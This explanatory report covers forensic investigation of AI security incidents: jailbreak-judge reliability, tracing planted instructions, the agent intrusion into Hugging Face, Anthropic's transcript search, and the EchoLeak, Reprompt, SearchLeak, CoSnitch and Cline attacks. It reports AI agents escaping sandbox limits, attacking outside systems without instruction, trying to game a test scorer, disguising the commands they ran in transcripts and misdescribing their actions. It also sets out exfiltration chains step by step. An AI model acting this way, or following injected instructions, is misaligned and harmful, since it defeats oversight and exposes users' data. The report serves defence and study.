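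It is harder to decide whether a long answer about a poison or a computer virus is really harmful. Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually use another language model to judge them, but different judges can give very different results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that, judged by fixed rules, worked on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the figures were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look more vulnerable than Sonnet instead of less. In another case, a judge that searched for set phrases reported no successes on any model, while a more elaborate judge put the rate as high as 43% for some of them.

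A judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, or the reverse. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, warns that single judges tend to count answers that begin with "Sure, here is" as successful jailbreaks even if nothing harmful follows. Judges can also miss harmful content surrounded by reassuring language. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) started from 596 answers labelled by people and added harmless framing around harmful text. This changed 57% to 100% of verdicts from general chat models used as judges, depending on the model. Adding a refusal sentence at the start was often enough. These changes altered at most 6.7% of verdicts from a classifier trained specifically for judging, but an attack designed using its published weights flipped 21 of 30 correct verdicts that the classifier had given with high confidence.

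A jailbroken model may begin a harmful answer with a refusal or disclaimer, so a developer's judge could miss a successful attack even when no one is trying to fool the judge.

Franco used a panel to reduce such errors. He ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and used a fast scorer to pick out apparent successes. Five models from five companies then judged each of these, and he counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. The panel rejected many of the apparent successes, confirming 15.5% of those from one attack on Claude Opus 4.8 but 93.8% of those from another on Fable 5.1. Franco used a different scorer for the second attack, which may explain part of the gap.

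Four of the five judges each rated between 58% and 67% of the same 6,840 answers as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% as harmful. With one judge that strict, the four-out-of-five rule often requires all the others to agree. An earlier version of the panel had three judges, and one of them confirmed nearly everything, which left the decision to a single vote. Franco's panel also saw only the answers that the fast scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the scorer had missed.

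An attack's success rate also depends on whether unanswered attempts are counted. In one family of attacks, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 responded to 56%. The attacks succeeded in 8.5% of all attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, which makes Fable 5 look considerably more robust. Among prompts that the models answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Both comparisons are correct, but most of Fable 5's advantage came from not responding.

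Developers can correct for a judge's mistakes if they measure them first. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags. The corrected number of successes is

flagged answers × precision ÷ recall

If a judge flags 100 answers with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, the best estimate is 75 harmful answers in total, including those the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that researchers publish both measures, calculated from a sample that people have labelled.

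The sample has to resemble the answers being judged, especially when an attack rarely works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, which is 198 answers. Its precision is then only 31%. If half the answers were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98%.

Another approach is to make the judge's task easier. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a "semantic reconstruction game" that replaces one open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, some of which use decoy prompts. The game is designed to avoid false positives, even if it misses some real successes. That is sensible for comparing attacks in a paper, but a developer checking a report about biological weapons would usually rather accept a false positive than miss a real success. The researchers tested the game only with small models and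 single answers, so it may behave differently on the long conversations in many real jailbreaks.

Agreement among models that an answer is harmful doesn't show that its instructions would work. Staff can test attack code on an isolated copy of the target, but nobody should test a method for making a pathogen, so a specialist has to read the answer and assess how accurate and complete it is. Specialists are scarce, so it makes sense to let models sort the answers first. But staff should also give the specialists a random sample of the answers the models rejected, or they won't find the successful attacks that the models missed.

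### Tracing an answer to planted text

After a prompt injection, staff may know that the answer was wrong but not which of several hundred emails or web pages caused it. Asking the model for its sources may not help, because the planted text may include an instruction to cite something else. Researchers have so far addressed this by developing methods that measure how much each passage influenced the answer.

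TracLLM narrows the search by dividing the passages into groups and estimating how much each group contributed to the answer. It keeps the K groups with the highest scores, where K is the number of passages the investigator wants to find, then splits each one in two and scores the halves. It repeats this until each group contains one passage.

One of several ways to compute the scores is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The investigator adds the groups to the model's input in many random orders and records how much each one raises the probability of the suspicious answer. Averaging these increases accounts for passages that work only in combination. TracLLM averages only the largest increases, because a passage that supplies half of a chain of reasoning adds little in orders where the other half is still missing.

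Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words. They planted the same malicious instruction five times in each document and split the text into 100-word passages. Precision is the share of passages a method picked that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages it found. The ranges cover three sets of documents.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
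|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 0.16–0.22 | 2–3 |
| Remove each passage in turn | 0.17–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |
| Shapley values without halving | 0.68–0.79 | 0.55–0.63 | 418–1,043 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |

TracLLM was the most accurate method, but testing each passage alone was almost as accurate and took about a hundredth of the time. The experiment suits that simpler method because any one copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer. It puts the method that removes one passage at a time at a disadvantage, because four copies always remain. TracLLM should have a bigger advantage when an attacker splits an instruction between documents. An investigator could try the quick method first and use TracLLM if no passage stands out.

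Several of the same researchers then built a faster tool, AttnTrace (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. Averaging these weights over a whole passage is misleading because most of its tokens don't matter, so AttnTrace uses only the tokens with the highest weights. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, because attention spreads out when several passages support the same answer. On the HotpotQA question set, AttnTrace reached 0.95 for both precision and recall, against 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM.

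AttnTrace uses a model's attention weights, which outsiders can't see in a closed model such as GPT-5. They can run it on an open model instead, but that model might respond to different text than the model that produced the answer did. The developer doesn't have this problem if it has kept the original version of the model. TracLLM can work on a closed model by comparing the wording of its answers instead of their probabilities.

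Agents are harder to investigate because one planted instruction can cause a series of actions mixed in with legitimate work. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to download software and upload it elsewhere. Text on the download page makes the agent add an attacker's access key to the user's account, do several other things and finally clear its own memory. An investigator who notices the cleared memory also needs to find the access key, or the attacker can still get in.

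Tools that follow data from one action to the next can miss the link here, because clearing the memory uses no data from the earlier steps. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which result led to which decision. It then compares every action with what the user's request would reasonably allow, considering the type of action, its target and any restrictions. Starting from the suspicious event, it traces the unauthorised actions back to the planted text. In a test that mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary actions, AgentTracer correctly identified where the planted text had entered in 94.17% of cases, and 93.56% of the steps in its reconstructed attacks were correct.

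AgentTracer needs a record of the agent's reasoning, and it excludes attacks that cause no action, such as an email that plants a malicious link in a summary. It also assumes that nobody has altered the logs, which was not a safe assumption in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. They found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. No human told them to. The investigators had the same task as after an attack by people, but they had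 far more material to examine, and the agents had often misdescribed what they were doing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff began investigating an intrusion after an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged it. The log of the attackers' actions contained more than 17,000 events, so staff used AI agents to put them in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

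Hugging Face first asked leading commercial models for help, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. METR's investigators also ran into cyber classifiers, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, advises against assuming that incident-response tools will work on real attack material.

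The traces were misleading. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes in an article for the security training organisation SANS that the logs were full of agents' monologues and code from the benchmark, some of which was indistinguishable from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee argues that this is safer than trusting a reconstruction of the incident that may include details the agents made up.

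Meanwhile OpenAI was following a separate trail without knowing where it led. The dates below come mainly from the company's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents in an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal server; staff take it offline | |
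| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 13 July | | Cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | | Announces the intrusion but doesn't know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A third alert points to agents in an ExploitGym test | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and tells the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials |
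| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 27 July | | Publishes a detailed timeline |
| 28 July | Says the research model was never meant for release, and reports access to four accounts on other services | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report on the same day as METR's | |

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations because both had found the same credentials. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. These matches are much stronger evidence than similar methods would be, because unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to share all of them.

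The public account became less flattering to OpenAI as the investigation continued. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report adds that the alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which were not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. It also discloses the June and early July alerts, and says that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

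Outsiders could see only fragments of the attack. The security company HiddenLayer recovered 510 files that the agents had left in two public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) covers less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Many of the files were encrypted, and none showed how the agents first got in. HiddenLayer notes that this gap is not evidence for or against the published explanation. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack* describes more attack code that another public repository had captured automatically, and exposed keys that the investigators helped to get removed.

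METR had much better material. OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, plus about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

This evidence also changed the apparent motive. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and HiddenLayer found stolen files that fitted this explanation. The agents' messages and reasoning suggested to METR that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and a good number were right. HiddenLayer had noted that the agents' tools looked like those of an intruder with much broader aims, and that the files could not establish intent.

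METR checked how complete its records were by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some sections were missing. This method can't find conversations outside the board, and the agents did use other channels. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the same server, which METR thought plausible but did not examine closely.

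At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were also partly false, because agents had disguised some actions so that the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. The disguises METR found were small, obvious experiments. But its search missed some known cases, and a perfect disguise might leave no sign. The investigators argue that they would expect to see some middling attempts if agents had also managed perfect ones. This is a fair argument, but it depends on the agents having improved gradually.

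The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for the team to read during its six days at OpenAI. It used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

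OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI's own report almost never quotes the agents' reasoning directly, as a critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, so its readers have to accept the company's interpretation of why its agents acted as they did.

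### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

Hugging Face knew it had suffered an intrusion, but Anthropic had to find out whether any of its tests had gone wrong unnoticed. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents.

The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

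Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

A two-stage search can miss an incident at either stage. The first stage discards any transcript in which internet access left no recognisable trace, so that transcript never reaches the second. In the second stage, Claude may accept the explanation given by the model it is reviewing. When Anthropic tested a different set of monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated.

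Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. To show that the search catches at least 95%, Anthropic would have to hide 59 realistic examples among the transcripts and find every one. The result also doesn't rule out less serious cases, and the search can't cover tests whose transcripts Anthropic doesn't hold.

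Anthropic's explanation changed along with its count. In July it said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what Mythos 5 had repeatedly written. Later it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps.

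Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its output. Its newer evidence has weaknesses too. The model's answers changed with the wording of the questions, and its answers acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when it was told its reply was private, against 13% otherwise. Other models graded most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and its employees for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

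## Finding which part of the system failed

Once staff can reproduce an attack, or reconstruct it from records, they can look for the part of the system that let it through. When a prompt injection steals data, several parts have usually failed. The attacker's text has to reach the model, get past any filter and change what the model does. The model also needs access to private data, and there must be a way for that data to leave the system. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack.

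### Following an attack link by link

The log of retrieved documents shows how the attacker's text entered the context, which is all the text the model uses to answer. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool results as possible routes, and notes that even a plain text file can contain planted instructions.

Many products have a filter that looks for such instructions before the model reads them. Analysts need to know whether the filter examined the text. A better filter might help if the existing one examined the text and let it through, but not if the text took a route that the filter doesn't cover.

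To check whether the model followed the planted text, staff can replay the user's request many times with and without it and compare the results. They can then list everything the model could read and do at the time, and compare that with what the task required. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* warns that its Copilot assistant inherits its user's permissions. Someone who has moved to another department may therefore still get answers drawn from the old department's files. Even if the employee has forgotten these files, an attacker can tell the assistant to search for them.

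Network records can show how the data left, for example in a link the user clicked, in a request for an image, or through a tool that posts to a public website. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns one bit of information by watching whether the model uses a tool.

Staff can confirm that an attack depended on a particular failure by fixing that failure in a test copy of the product and running the attack again. But if the attack depended on several failures, fixing any one of them will stop it, so this test can't identify a single root cause. When analysts name one failure as the cause, they are partly deciding which failure the company should repair.

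The test can also mislead when the attacker has more than one route. If two websites can each receive the stolen data, blocking one leaves the attack working, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the route out doesn't matter. Staff should block the whole function, such as loading any outside image, before they rule out that part of the system.

### Why engineers often cut the outlet

The chance that one malicious email leads to a leak is the product of the chances at each link, where each chance assumes that the earlier links have already failed. Suppose the assistant retrieves the email half the time, the filter misses 10% of planted instructions, and the model obeys 40% of those it reads. If the private data and the outlet are always available, the chance is

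0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.02

An attacker who sends 1,000 such emails can expect about 20 leaks. If the filter misses only 1% of instructions, the expected number falls to two. If the developer closes the outlet completely, the number falls to zero, however badly the other parts perform.

The filter's figure is also an average over many attacks, so it can understate the risk from a particular one. If an attacker finds a wording that the filter always misses and sends it to everyone, the filter's factor becomes 1 and the expected number of leaks rises to 200.

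Microsoft calls injection filters and protective system prompts probabilistic, because they only make an attack less likely. A deterministic measure guarantees that a particular attack can't succeed, even though the model is unpredictable. Microsoft prefers deterministic measures where they exist, but says that detecting every planted instruction this way is an unsolved research problem. It therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed, and tries to stop them from causing harm. For example, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an assistant could leak data by displaying an image, Microsoft blocked that route, along with some kinds of link.

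An outlet is easier to block because ordinary software can check where a request is going without understanding the text. David C also recommends such limits, and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Closing an outlet also usually takes less away from users. An assistant that can't load pictures from unknown websites is still useful, but one that can't read email from outside the company has lost much of its purpose.

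The approach works only if developers know every outlet through which data can leave the system, and each new tool may add one. It also doesn't stop attacks that don't need to send data anywhere. For example, a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV only wants a better score, which the model gives in its answer.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI products, spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They reported the attack privately to Microsoft, which fixed the vulnerability before they published the details in June 2025.

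*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) retrace the attack chain from public material in *EchoLeak*. They did not reproduce the attack, so their case study helps explain Aim's findings but doesn't independently confirm them.

The attacker in this scenario is outside the victim's company and has no access to its Copilot, but can email an employee. That email first has to enter Copilot's context. Copilot searches for material relevant to each question, so it would retrieve an email about one subject only when the employee asked about that subject. The researchers wrote an email that covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked.

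Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions was the first protection to fail. The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia says that developers lack good examples of real injections to train such classifiers on. More examples would probably help, but people routinely email each other instructions, and the same sentence may be harmless in one message and hostile in another.

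The model then followed the instructions to take the most sensitive information in its context and attach it to the attacker's web address. Copilot could read this information because the employee could. Nothing in the product stopped an outsider from using an email to direct what Copilot did with the company's internal files.

Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia considers it the central warning sign in the attack. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to fetch something for it.

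Copilot could not send the data by email on its own, so the researchers had it put a link to the attacker's address in its answer. Microsoft's output filter was supposed to remove links to outside websites, but it missed some ways of writing them. Because of this second failure, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

They removed the need for a click by using an image, which a browser normally requests as soon as it displays a page. The request would carry the stolen data in the image's address. The output filter missed the image, as it had missed the link.

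At this stage, a content security policy still protected the Copilot page. The policy listed the websites from which the browser could load pictures. The attacker's website was not on the list, but some approved websites offered services that would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without this condition. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker's server with the data attached.

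EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the data could leave without the employee clicking anything. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, which most users of an email assistant would eventually do.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source. The victim might have noticed a broken picture but would have had no obvious reason to connect this with the email. An investigator would have needed Copilot's internal record of the documents it had retrieved.

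GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Aim knew of no affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". Of the three, only Microsoft has Copilot's internal records, so the other two statements add little independent evidence.

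Microsoft and Aim described the possible damage differently. In its later security advisory, Microsoft wrote that EchoLeak could take "limited data" under certain conditions. Ravia wrote that it could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Both descriptions are defensible, because the context holds only a small part of what the employee can read, but the attacker's instructions tell Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in that context.

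Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences with the steps of the attack and expected four of them to stop the zero-click leak. Three of the four restrict how data can leave the system: a list of permitted web addresses, a stricter policy on what the browser may load, and a company server that fetches only approved pictures. The fourth requires human approval when outside content is involved. They refer to "our tests" in one place, but elsewhere they call the comparison theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, so it is best read as an argument.

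The comparison also underrates the rule of using only internal sources by default, which it marks as failing to stop the final leak. Elsewhere, Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That argument is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

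### The Copilot attacks that followed

In July 2025, a month after Aim published its findings, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by looking for variants and protecting against the general class of problem. Varonis, a data security company, has since published three more attacks on Copilot products, and some of their steps resembled those in earlier attacks.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot runs a prompt contained in the link as if the victim had typed it. The attack then uses Copilot's own ability to fetch web pages to send out personal data. Copilot had a safeguard against sending such data to outside websites, but it checked only the first web request, so a repeated request could get through.

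After that first request, the attacker's server could reply with further instructions based on the information it had already received, so an investigator with only the original link would not know what the attacker had taken. The attack could continue after the victim closed the Copilot tab. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis says the attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

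A similar attack did affect those customers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a link could carry a prompt into the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can look through a user's email, calendar and company files. Copilot then wrote an answer containing a picture whose address included the stolen data. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such pictures harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the picture, because it displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it.

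The content security policy should have stopped that request from reaching the attacker. But the policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and one of Bing's services would fetch an outside address, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Bing was on the list of approved websites that Ravia published in 2025. The same route may not have worked then, but anyone checking the list for services that forward requests had reason to examine Bing.

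Varonis argues that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses. Without the link that carried a prompt, the attacker couldn't get a picture into the answer. If the safeguard had acted sooner, the browser wouldn't have requested the picture. Without Bing, the policy would have blocked the request. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and reports that nobody exploited it. It says Microsoft had already fixed the problem and customers didn't need to do anything.

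In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another attack on Copilot Personal that used a prompt carried in a link. This one also used an undocumented option that ran the prompt without the user's confirmation. The researchers learned of the option by repeatedly asking Copilot why prompts couldn't run automatically. If the victim had connected Copilot to Gmail or Google Drive, the attacker could search those as well. Varonis had reported the flaw in December 2025 and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

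| Attack | How the instructions got in | Protections that failed | Private data within reach | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from a stranger | Injection classifier, link filter and picture policy | The user's work email, files and chats | A picture request forwarded by Teams |
| Reprompt | Prompt carried in a link | Data safeguard that checked only the first request | Personal details and past conversations | Copilot's web fetching |
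| SearchLeak | Prompt carried in a link | Clean-up that came too late, and picture policy | The user's work email, calendar and files | A picture request forwarded by Bing |
| CoSnitch | Prompt carried in a link | User confirmation | Connected email, files and calendar, and Copilot's memory | Copilot's web fetching |

In all four attacks, the model obeyed the attacker and could reach private data because its user could. Several of the failed safeguards covered only part of the problem. The link filter in EchoLeak missed some ways of writing a link, the safeguard in Reprompt covered only the first request, and the clean-up in SearchLeak covered the answer only once it was finished. The lesson about cutting off the outlet for data therefore held, but Microsoft hadn't cut it off everywhere.

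Four cases can't show which weaknesses are most common in AI products. Varonis found three of the four and returned to the same entry point each time, so that entry point recurs partly because of what its researchers were looking for.

CoSnitch also included a method that didn't need a way to send data out. A web page could contain hidden instructions that made Copilot save something to its long-term memory when the user asked for a summary. In one test, the researchers used this to make Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The saved instruction would remain until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password.

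Companies have already tried something similar on real users. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, instructing the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Blocking external images would not prevent this, because the companies wanted to influence later answers and did not need to take data. A developer would have to stop links and web pages from writing to the assistant's memory without the user's approval.

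### A coding agent with too many permissions

The main failure in Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, was also not at the outlet. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent running on Claude to sort the bug reports and requests that people post on Cline's GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that anyone with a GitHub account could use the agent to attack Cline's releases.

The software inserted the title of each post directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them in a title. The agent had permission to run commands, change files and browse the web, although it needed little more than to read files and use a few GitHub functions. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, the agent ran his code every time.

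The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub credentials, and the only secret directly exposed was the key for using Claude. But the agent shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could plant code in this store and wait for the publishing job to run it. The code could then steal the job's credentials, which could also be used to publish the versions ordinary users installed.

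Three sets of permissions were therefore too broad: the agent's tools, its access to the shared files, and the credentials for the nightly versions. Khan recommended narrowing each one. A model that was harder to fool would have lowered the risk, but the maintainers had no good reason to let a stranger's bug report trigger commands on a machine that shared files with their release process.

Cline removed the agent on 9 February 2026, the day Khan published his findings. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version was available for about eight hours, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), and its only change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the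 security company Endor Labs judged the impact low.

Khan had also seen signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Whoever made the unauthorised release must have obtained a publishing credential, but they may not have used a prompt injection to get it.

### Whether prompt injection is a bug

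Cline's maintainers could change the agent's permissions, but they couldn't guarantee that Claude would ignore a stranger's instructions. People who study these attacks disagree about whether that weakness is a bug to fix or a property of current models to work around.

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four problems in Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed its system prompt. Microsoft replied that they did not qualify as vulnerabilities under its criteria, according to the security vendor TecnetOne. Microsoft's general position is that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability" but becomes one when it has a security impact, such as leaking a user's data or taking an action the user didn't intend.

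This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because any document in the context is supposed to influence the answer, and much of that influence is harmless. But it can make a company slow to act on an incomplete chain. An injection that can only change an answer today might leak data once the developer adds a tool or someone finds a way to send data out. Even if a report doesn't qualify for a bounty or a CVE, it makes sense to keep it and retest it when the product changes.

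When an injection has an impact, Microsoft records it much like any other software bug. It classed EchoLeak as an injection flaw and SearchLeak as command injection. Both categories describe software that fails to neutralise special elements in its input, such as the characters that mark a database command. David C's contrast with SQL injection suggests that these categories fit prompt injection poorly, because any ordinary sentence might work as an instruction to a model.

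David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary software, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that they can't remove the same weakness from current language models. He advises limiting what a confused model can do.

Aim also regards EchoLeak as more than an ordinary bug, and told Fortune that it came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents. But Aim is more hopeful about stopping such attacks while the product is running. Ravia compares scope violations with stack overflows, a type of memory error that let attackers take over programs. Once engineers had defined these errors precisely, they developed a specific protection that made most of the attacks impractical. Microsoft draws a different lesson from the same history,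 that engineers can leave some errors in place if they prevent attackers from exploiting them.

Aim sells protection against scope violations, which gives it a reason to present them as serious and solvable. Ravia doesn't report how many attacks Aim's product catches or how often it blocks legitimate email. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product advertised as stopping prompt injection completely.

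The Copilot cases support both sides because they involved two kinds of failure. The incomplete link filter, the late clean-up and the services that forwarded requests were ordinary bugs that engineers knew how to fix. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions was a general weakness that the next attack could still exploit.

A company that treats prompt injection only as a bug can fix the reported route, test the repair and close the report. This gives someone a clear responsibility and a deadline, but the company may stop too early. After EchoLeak, closing the route through Teams was necessary, but the list of approved websites still included Bing. A repair should at least cover every approved service that forwards requests.

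A company that treats it only as a property of models may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a useful report because nobody can make a model immune, even though one of the company's own filters has an obvious gap. The label can also obscure who is responsible. Ravia says that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Microsoft decided which files it could read and which websites its page could contact. Similarly, Anthropic made the model that Cline used, but Cline's maintainers let it run commands.

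If some injections will always succeed, the most thorough repair is to change what the model may do after it reads untrusted text. David C cites a rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule came from a discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. Under it, Copilot would lose access to internal files while reading an outsider's email, and Cline's agent could have done only what any stranger on GitHub could do.

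The rule would have stopped both attacks, but it would also prevent an employee from asking Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's own contract. Developers can allow some tasks like this by asking the user to approve each sensitive action. Outlook already does this by leaving the user to send any email that Copilot drafts. Microsoft acknowledges that such approvals make a product less convenient. If neither narrower permissions nor approvals reduce the risk enough, David C says the task may not be a good use for a language model.

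## The disputed Claude Fable 5 report of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether an attack on Claude Fable 5 had produced anything harmful. Amazon researchers had got the model to find software flaws after it refused a similar request. Officials thought this was serious enough to end public access to the model. Anthropic thought finding the flaws was routine security work, which its classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

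| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| About 10 June | A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US treasury secretary about his researchers' findings |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
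| 15 June | Talks in Washington end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The department lets a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

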